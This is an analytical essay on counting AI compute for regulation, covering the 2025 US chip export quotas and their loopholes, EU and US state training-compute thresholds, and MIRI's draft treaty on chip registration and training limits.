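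The bureau wanted the large clusters of chips that train the most advanced AI models to stay in the United States or in countries it trusted. Eighteen close allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt from the quotas. China, Russia, Iran and 20 other places, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists, could expect the bureau to refuse them chips. All other countries, large or small, had the same quota.

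### How the rule scored a chip

The quota's unit was total processing performance (TPP), a score that American export rules give each chip:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts.

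Each country's quota was 790,000,000 TPP for 2025, 2026 and 2027 together. Dividing by the H100's score gives

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this figure to 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

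TPP gives faster chips more weight. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same quota would have allowed only about 22,000 of them. The uranium cap had no such weighting, so a kilogram enriched to 2% counted as much as one enriched to 3.67%.

But TPP doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same score as the H100, although it reads data from memory about 40% faster, which helps a lot when running large models. A country that used its quota on H200s would have got more useful computing than one that used the same quota on H100s.

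The rule counted only chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. The density test covers chips that a designer has trimmed to score just under 4,800. Weaker chips did not count, however many there were, much as natural uranium did not count toward Iran's cap.

### A count of licences

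To apply the quota, the bureau planned to add up the TPP that it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025, according to the regulation's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule called the quota a "cumulative installed base", although that term suggests the chips present in a country.

Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the quotas. A country that had imported 100,000 H100s in 2024 could still have imported as many more as a country that had none. Under an equivalent rule for Iran, the IAEA would have started its count at zero on Implementation Day and ignored the uranium already there.

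A licence is only permission to ship, so a company could reserve quota it did not need. To prevent this, the bureau required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year. The regulation does not cover what would happen to the count if a licence expired unused.

In its introduction to the rule, the bureau promised that chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale would stop counting toward the country's quota. The regulation required approved data-centre companies to report such losses twice a year. But it set no equivalent requirement for ordinary licence holders and gave no method for subtracting lost chips, so in practice the count would probably only have gone up.

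The starting date for the count was also unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* first gave it as 1 January 2025, and a later version changed it to 13 January. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Before the rule, they had needed no licence to sell to many countries, so sales to those countries between the starting date and 15 May would have produced no licences for the bureau to count.

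The quota also did not cover computing that a country rented from abroad. A bank in a quota country could run its AI on chips in Norway without affecting either country's quota. The rule restricted such rentals only for training the most advanced models. Chips located in a quota country counted toward that country's quota even if foreigners rented all of them.

The quota limited new purchases, and it was a poor measure of the computing power a country had or could use. It was practical, though, because the bureau already had the licences on file, while counting the chips themselves would have required inspections or reliable reports from data centres in well over a hundred countries. The bureau also planned to publish the running totals on its website, so outsiders could have known both the counting rule and the count. In Iran's case, they could not have known both for most of 2016.

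### What stayed out of the count

A country can import chips in several ways without using its quota. The limits below are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total TPP.

| Chips | Limit outside the country quota |
|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 H100-equivalents per owner per year |
| Data centres of approved companies from the US and allied countries | 7% of the company's computing power in any one quota country, and 25% in all of them |
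| Data centres of other approved companies | 40,000 H100-equivalents per company per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Chips that private firms hold for development, production or storage | None |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centres | None |

The allowances for approved companies could exceed a country's quota. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in a single country whose quota was 50,000. By 2027 one approved local company could have had more than six times the country quota, and the rule allowed several such companies in the same country.

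The bureau based the local companies' allowances on the size of the cluster needed to train the largest models, and set them about a year behind the leading edge. In return, approved companies had to guard their buildings, vet their staff, report their chips and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

The nuclear deal excluded reactor fuel from Iran's count because Iran could not easily enrich it. Chips in approved data centres work as well as any others, so they were excluded from the quota because of who controlled them. That was reasonable for a rule meant to keep computing power under trusted control. Its weakness was that a host government might ignore a company's precautions and take the chips.

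The exclusion for chips in factories and warehouses protected supply chains, because server makers in quota countries import chips only to send them on. Firms had to record how many chips entered and left each site, and update the records at least every six months. The uranium cap was stricter on this point, since it counted material still moving through the plant.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, above the floor of 4,800, but a licence exception covered chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Three of these cards have about the same TPP as one H100, but they are harder to combine into a large cluster because they have less memory and slower connections, so exempting them made some sense. However, the exception depended on how the manufacturer designed and marketed the card, regardless of how the buyer used it.

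This exception also weakens one of the industry's complaints. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the bureau that its licensing and quotas covered a vast array of mainstream products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). That was overstated for gaming cards but fairer for data-centre chips. A company that wanted 2,000 of those chips for ordinary business software would have needed a licence and used up part of its country's quota.

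### Doubling a country's chips with small orders

The small-order exception allowed each owner chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s. The bureau counted only licensed chips, so it did not count these orders, which needed no licence.

Suppose a country has used its whole quota and has 50,000 H100s. The number of small buyers needed to import as many again in one year is

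790,000,000 / 26,900,000 ≈ 29.4

Thirty unrelated buyers could therefore have doubled the country's stock within a year. Ten could have done so by buying the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027. The allowance also renewed every January, so 15 buyers could each have bought 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. In every case the official total would have stayed at 50,000.

The bureau defended the exception by saying that such quantities were "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". By its own figures, this was true of each buyer, since 1,700 H100s were about 4% of the cluster it considered a year behind the leading edge in early 2025. Thirty hospitals and universities with 1,700 chips each, all in different buildings, would also struggle to train one large model together.

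However, the exception limited what each owner could import, not how many chips could be in one place. Its text did not stop 30 owners from putting their chips in the same data centre and hiring the same operator. Another clause let an owner from an allied country count its purchases against the allowance of the company that would operate the chips. One American firm could therefore have owned far more chips than the normal limit allowed if enough different companies operated them.

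### Splitting and smuggling

The bureau anticipated that buyers might split a large order among several companies, so it defined the owner as the "ultimate parent entity", which made subsidiaries share a single allowance. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through distributors, and buyers had to certify that they had not already reached the limit. Companies with a parent in China could not use the exception.

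These precautions restrained honest groups of companies more than smugglers. A new shell company with hidden backers would look like an independent parent, and nothing but its own word would support its certificate. The seller had to send the bureau a copy of the certificate within 30 days after shipping. Only shipments of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, required advance notice, so a buyer could have received its full allowance in nine smaller batches without the bureau knowing about any of them beforehand.

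In the rule, the bureau cited credible reports of Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic urged the government to lower the small-order limit because of the risk of smuggling.

A lower limit would have made splitting orders more laborious, but it would also have required licences for many more ordinary purchases. The bureau expected the rule to produce only about 800 extra submissions, a number that would have been hard to keep to if every small buyer had needed a licence. It would have been better to keep the exception and count small orders toward the country's total. The bureau was already going to receive a certificate for each sale, so it could have counted these chips without requiring a licence.

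Smuggling would also have made the count wrong in the other direction. If someone had secretly moved 5,000 licensed chips from a quota country to China, the chips would still have counted toward the first country's quota. When the bureau withdrew the rule, it issued guidance on spotting such diversion. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Wiley, lists warning signs from the guidance, including an unknown delivery address, a customer whose headquarters the seller cannot identify, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to use the chips. The guidance also advises sellers to check when the customer was incorporated. These checks are better suited to finding shell companies than a certificate from the buyer is.

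### The quotas after May 2025

The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It did not promptly remove the text, and in late August 2026 CustomsMobile's copy of the export regulations still included an instruction for applicants to calculate TPP for countries with a quota. According to LexBlog's summary, later guidance confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent in China still needed a licence wherever they were located. That requirement predated the quotas.

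The next volume limit applied to China, which had been ineligible for a quota. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X there in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each application on its merits, rather than presume refusal, if the chip scored less than 21,000 TPP and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth test covers part of what TPP misses, but it determines only which chips are eligible, not how much each one counts.

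The volume limit caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of comparable shipments in the United States, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). If American customers took 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau. That is four times what an ordinary quota country could have licensed in three years under the 2025 rule. The allowance grows with American sales, so it protects American buyers from shortages better than it limits China's total. Sellers must also show that there is enough supply in the United States.

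Like the 2025 quota, the ratio covers new shipments and leaves out chips already in the country. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies make themselves. The rule applies only to exports from the United States, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials will still, by default, refuse licences for the same chips shipped from anywhere else. Each product needs laboratory testing in the United States before export. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so they pass through American customs on their way to testing. The government probably collects its fee there, through a 25% import duty announced the day before the rule. Officials can also count the chips at customs, whereas the 2025 quota tallied licences and provided no such checkpoint.

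## Counting training computation under EU and US state law

The chip quotas limited how much hardware a country could import. The European Union, California and New York instead set thresholds for the computation that goes into training a single AI model. A developer may cross a threshold but then takes on extra duties. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

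| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft and attack |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force | Report safety incidents; large developers also write a safety framework |
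| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety protocols |

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training runs at half that speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks, and 100,000 reach 10^26 in the same time.

Lawmakers amended two of these laws in 2026 without changing the figures. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change the 10^25 threshold in Article 51. New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

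The European Commission can change the EU threshold on its own. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one. California's legislature kept more control. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations.

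### What happens at 10^25

The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities") and therefore poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training computation before the main run starts.

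A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact warrant it.

These procedures make an error in the count less serious than it was under Iran's cap, where an excess of 2.2 kg was a breach. A company breaks the AI Act by failing to notify or to carry out its duties. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated 2026), and the Commission has been able to impose fines since then. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

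### What the European Commission counts

The Act gives three examples of what to include: pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (later training for narrower purposes) and generating synthetic data (material that an AI model produces for use in training). The European Commission adds a general rule that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and then gives specific cases.

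| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Later training by the same provider | Yes, even after release |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the provider discards |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model | No |
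| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |

(A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up.)

The EU count is more like separative work than like Iran's cap, because it measures effort, including effort spent on material the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, since the company needed all of them to find the ten. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the company uses none of the results, its computation doesn't count, because the experiment improved the model only through what the researchers learned. By the same reasoning, an abandoned training run should not count unless the company reuses its weights.

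This is a sensible way to track what went into a model, but it makes the count jump. The compute used to generate a thousand samples is left out if none of them are used, but all of it counts if even one is.

The exclusion for public synthetic data is harder to defend. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public material, which is true of chatbot text that strangers post online. But as worded, the exclusion also covers data that a company generates and publishes itself. A company just over the threshold could get back under it by publishing that data, though most would probably not want to share it with competitors.

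The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission published the guidelines a year before it could fine anyone, and it explained several of its choices. By contrast, the Joint Commission kept its rule on Iran's waste confidential for most of a year.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A provider can work from its hardware. If N chips run for L seconds, each with a peak speed of H operations a second, and the training uses a fraction U of that speed, the computation is

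C = N × L × H × U

One of the European Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At half the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The alternative is to work from the size of the model and its data. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The 6 arises because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of them.

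Each method has its own errors. If a company using the hardware method assumes that its chips ran at 50% of peak speed when they ran at 40%, its estimate will be a quarter too high. The hardware method can also include work that need not count, such as tests run on the same chips. The formula avoids this second error but requires a record of the tokens used in every stage of training.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that providers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would point to a mistake or a false report. It also suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation. The Commission lets providers use either method, or another of their choice, and accepts an error of 30%, but it asks for the total to two significant figures.

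*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the threshold laws rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, could weigh Iran's cylinders. If their measurements had carried a 30% error, the 205 kg of uranium they reported in July 2019 could have been anything from 144 to 267 kg, and nobody could have said whether Iran had crossed the cap. A wide margin of error is easier to accept for a threshold that sorts models into two groups, since most models will be far from the threshold.

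### A model that crosses the line

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The hardware formula gives the same answer for 8,000 H100s running at half their peak speed for nearly 25 days.

The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its computation for training after the main run. The same share here would add 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

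Suppose also that some of the 14 trillion tokens were synthetic. An older model with 200 billion parameters generated 5 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best 500 billion. Generating text needs only two operations per parameter for each token, so the 5 trillion tokens took 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the company counts | Total | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
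| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training and the synthetic data it kept | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and all the synthetic data | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the guidelines, the last row is correct. If the company had published the synthetic data, the second row would apply, and the model would still be over the threshold. Without the reinforcement learning, whether the model was over would depend only on whether the discarded samples counted. All five totals are close enough to the threshold that a 30% error could put the true figure on the other side.

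### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties as a provider cover the modification. If the original posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

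The threshold is relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's total uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model posed a systemic risk. For other models, it uses a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. A company modifying a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has a reason to find out the total, because its threshold would then be 10^25 FLOP instead of about 3.3 × 10^24.

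The rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. In the example above, reinforcement learning takes 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the pre-training total, and the model crosses the threshold if the original developer does this work. If a second company does it, the finished model could be identical, but that company does not become a provider because its modification is under a third of the original training computation, and the first company need not count training that was not done on its behalf. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying below a third, much as thirty small buyers could have doubled a country's chips under the 2025 quota.

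The Commission can close the gap because the one-third figure is only "indicative" of a significant change in the model, and because it can designate a model whatever its total training computation. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present. The rule reasonably spares ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own needs, but it works less well when a modifier adds a lot of capability with little computation.

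### Later training and distillation in state law

The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications count toward California's 10^26 threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If every figure in the example were ten times larger, reinforcement learning would take the model over California's threshold as well. Generating synthetic data is not on the list, so a developer could argue that it does not count.

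California has no one-third rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative across initial training and later modifications. Read literally, this means a small company could become a frontier developer by slightly fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations. The consequences would be limited, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

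Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. In the EU, the computation used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, but the computation used to generate private text for the smaller model does. If training the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the smaller model took 3 × 10^24, including generating the text, the smaller model is well below the threshold.

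New York's RAISE Act originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model to have similar capabilities, if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment removed this provision and a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million to train.

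Adopting California's definition spares companies from applying two tests. The old provision would also have been hard to apply, because so much online text now comes from AI models that a developer may train on a frontier model's outputs without knowing it. Still, training computation is the least reliable guide to what a model can do when the model is distilled, and the $5 million floor would have excluded most small projects. A narrower rule for deliberate distillation would have been better than none. The EU's exclusion is easier to accept because the Commission can still designate a distilled model.

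### Computation spent when people use a model

All these laws count the computation used to build a model but not to run it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If it instead makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it uses 10,000 times as much computation, but its training total stays the same.

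Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also cites earlier work listing four ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model is used. The EU guidelines largely cover the first three, because they count later training and the computation behind reused weights, but they do not address the fourth.

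*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU threshold might miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators stretched the meaning of computation used for training. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, partly answer this objection by counting the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, including attempts that the developer discards.

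Counting the computation used to run a model, as well as to train it, would require a new kind of measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another's computation would score the same if it used a hundred times as much when running.

The proposal captures the trade-off, but the computation a model uses after training varies from one use to the next. One customer may pay for a quick answer and another for a week of reasoning, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model with as much computation as they like. Adding up all use would mostly measure how popular a model is. Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a standard amount of computation per task, but that would measure capability rather than count computation.

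### The case for a measure that is cheap to apply

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened, but they still prefer a computation threshold to the alternatives for a first selection of models. Developers can estimate the figure before training, outsiders can check it without seeing a company's methods, and the threshold mainly affects companies that can afford the duties. Capability tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to address, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Ansari criticizes relying on thresholds alone but also considers them useful for this first selection.

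The level of the EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is harder to defend than the method. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

The main argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP today may therefore be more capable than one that used 10^26 a few years ago. If regulators want to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, they should lower the threshold over time.

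But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold as those models advance. The Commission can designate efficient models that fall below the threshold. Unless the threshold rises, providers of outdated models above it must contest the presumption one at a time. Raising it to 10^26 would spare providers and the Commission that work for a while, but if the 2028 forecast is right, even that threshold would soon cover several times as many models as Erben and colleagues had in mind.

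## Counting chips and models in draft AI treaties

The training thresholds in EU and American law put duties on developers but don't limit what they can build or own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and puts nearly all AI chips under inspection, while people could keep using existing models.

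The paper concedes that the political will for this does not exist and calls its numbers best guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens in almost the same words and warns that its writers are not well versed in international law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, condenses the draft but does not revise it.

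Scher and colleagues borrow from nuclear arms control. They compare chip monitoring with IAEA safeguards and use "breakout" to mean an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene. They mention Iran as a case where foreign intelligence helped the IAEA, but they do not cite the 300 kg cap as a precedent for their chip rules. Neither they nor the AI companies make that cap part of their case, so any parallel with chips, models or perplexity is an outside analogy.

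### Where the draft starts counting

The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, using the same performance score (TPP) as the American quotas. A group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", and a country may have one only in a facility it has declared to the coalition's technical body. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a task together.

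A group of chips also counts as a covered cluster if it has more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them would be covered, although their TPP only equals that of ten H100s.

Each country would have 120 days to gather its clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and the country would update it every 90 days.

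The draft sets no limit on the total number of chips. A country could register a million H100s and comply if inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. The closest provision to a stockpile cap would let the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips made each year. This is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips that would speed its path to superintelligence if it left the agreement. Iran's cap had the same purpose, but the draft names no figure and would restrict new production, not existing stocks.

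Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because of how much training so few chips can do. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, the level at which the draft bans training. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. A higher threshold would make violations easier to detect, since 16 chips is well below the size that Scher and colleagues are confident of finding. They think that data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

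### Warehouses, broken chips and gaming cards

| Chips | Do they count? | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed in a warehouse | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents | Little |
| Broken, surplus or switched off | Yes, until inspectors certify their destruction | Approved methods of destruction |
| Consumer graphics cards | Probably, if enough are together | The exact definition of an AI chip |
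| In groups of 16 or fewer | No | Whether to lower the line, perhaps to 8 |
| Abroad | On the register of the member country where they are | Chips already in countries outside the agreement |
| Used only to run models | Yes | How to verify the use |

Under this draft treaty, chips stored in a warehouse would count even if they are not plugged in, because they are in one place. The American quotas left out chips that private firms held in storage. The treaty's technical body would track each new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster, and moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval.

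Broken and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body certifies that they no longer exist, and owners may not sell the parts without permission. By contrast, the Joint Commission accepted the label "unrecoverable" for Iran's waste without a test. The stricter rule burdens a chip owner much less than it would have burdened Iran, because the total number of chips is not capped. A broken chip only has to be stored and registered, while each kilogram of residue that counted used up part of Iran's 300 kilogram allowance.

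The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI. Hardware made for other purposes, which would include graphics cards, "may" count if people can repurpose it, and the precise wording is left to an annex. The draft's notes favor counting capacity over separating AI chips from other chips. On that reading, about 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 cards would exceed the threshold (253,184 / 5,300). A gaming café with 50 such computers would therefore need to become a declared facility, which is presumably unintended. The annex could exempt it, but an exemption based on how the manufacturer markets the card would bring back a weakness of the American rule.

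Groups of 16 or fewer chips are a bigger problem, because the draft does not limit how many such groups a country may have. A country could keep 16 H100s at each of 1,000 sites, and none would appear on the register. Those 16,000 chips would cost about $500 million and would be twice as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed.

The draft does forbid countries from breaking up a cluster to stay below the threshold, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or linking small groups of chips together. It also restricts research into training methods that work across scattered sites. This is tighter than the American exemption for small orders, which let different owners put their chips in one building. But inspectors would have to discover the links, and governments only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. The authors considered registering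 every sale above one H100-equivalent but decided against it, because they expect few loose chips once the clusters are registered. That seems optimistic for a state willing to spend $500 million. A sales register would be a modest addition to an agreement that already tracks every chip from the factory.

Chips abroad would be registered by the country they are in, so a German company's cluster in Norway would go on Norway's register if both countries had joined. Exported chips would not disappear from view the way the heavy water in Oman largely did, because another member would have to register them and sales to non-members face a presumption of refusal. The text is less clear about a cluster that a member's company already owns in a non-member country when the agreement takes effect. Article V covers clusters within a member's "jurisdiction", which might or might not extend to a company's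 foreign property.

Non-members could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. The paper mentions banning these rentals too if necessary. In a later post, MIRI argued that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to rented computing could deter development elsewhere without every country joining.

Chips that only run models count in full, but their owners may keep using them. Inspectors would have several ways to check that the chips aren't training models, such as measuring power, rerunning declared jobs or limiting the speed of the cables between chips. Slower cables would hinder training, which with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

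The technical body would settle many of the remaining details. Its head could change the cluster size or the training limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore block any lasting reinterpretation, much as any participant could in the Joint Commission. The article that sets up both bodies does not require them to publish their decisions. Such a requirement would be worth adding, given the trouble that secrecy caused over Iran's waste.

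### Training limits and models that already exist

The draft prohibits any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and the data. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban would cover training runs of a size that was already common when the draft was written. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

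Existing models stay legal whatever their size. According to the paper, 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025, and there was no feasible way to stop people from using those whose weights were already public. The draft instead restricts modification by counting any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training", which it bans above 10^23 FLOP.

The 16-chip line does little to enforce this lower limit, because 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at the assumed speed. The two years needed to train a forbidden new model on unregistered chips are a real obstacle, but someone improving an old model would need about ten weeks. Halving the permitted cluster to 8 chips would only lengthen this to about five months.

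The articles that set the limits also do not say whether compute is totaled across successive training runs on one model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each fall under the ban's threshold but together come to nearly 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, so the gap matters more below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody has to report anything. A rule that all of a model's training since the agreement began counts toward the limit would close the gap on paper. The European Commission already counts later training by the same company this way.

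### What a stock of models would consist of

The draft restricts making models but not possessing them. If a later treaty limited how many powerful models a country or company could have, it would have to define what counts as one model.

| What might count | Reason to count it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights | Each copy can do work | A popular service needs thousands of copies |
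| Every distinct set of weights | Copies add no new ability | Changing a single number makes a new set |
| Training checkpoints | Training can resume from them | One run leaves many, most of them weak |
| Distilled versions | They keep much of the ability | They may share no weights with the original |
| Unreleased internal models | They may be the strongest | Outsiders do not know that they exist |
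| Downloaded open weights | Anyone can run or modify them | Nobody knows who has them |

Counting copies of models would mostly measure how many servers a company runs, which a chip register already shows. Counting distinct sets of weights would not work either, because developers routinely store the same model with fewer digits per weight to save memory. This changes every number in the file but barely changes how the model behaves. A workable rule would count families, meaning an original model and everything made from its weights, and judge each family by its most capable member.

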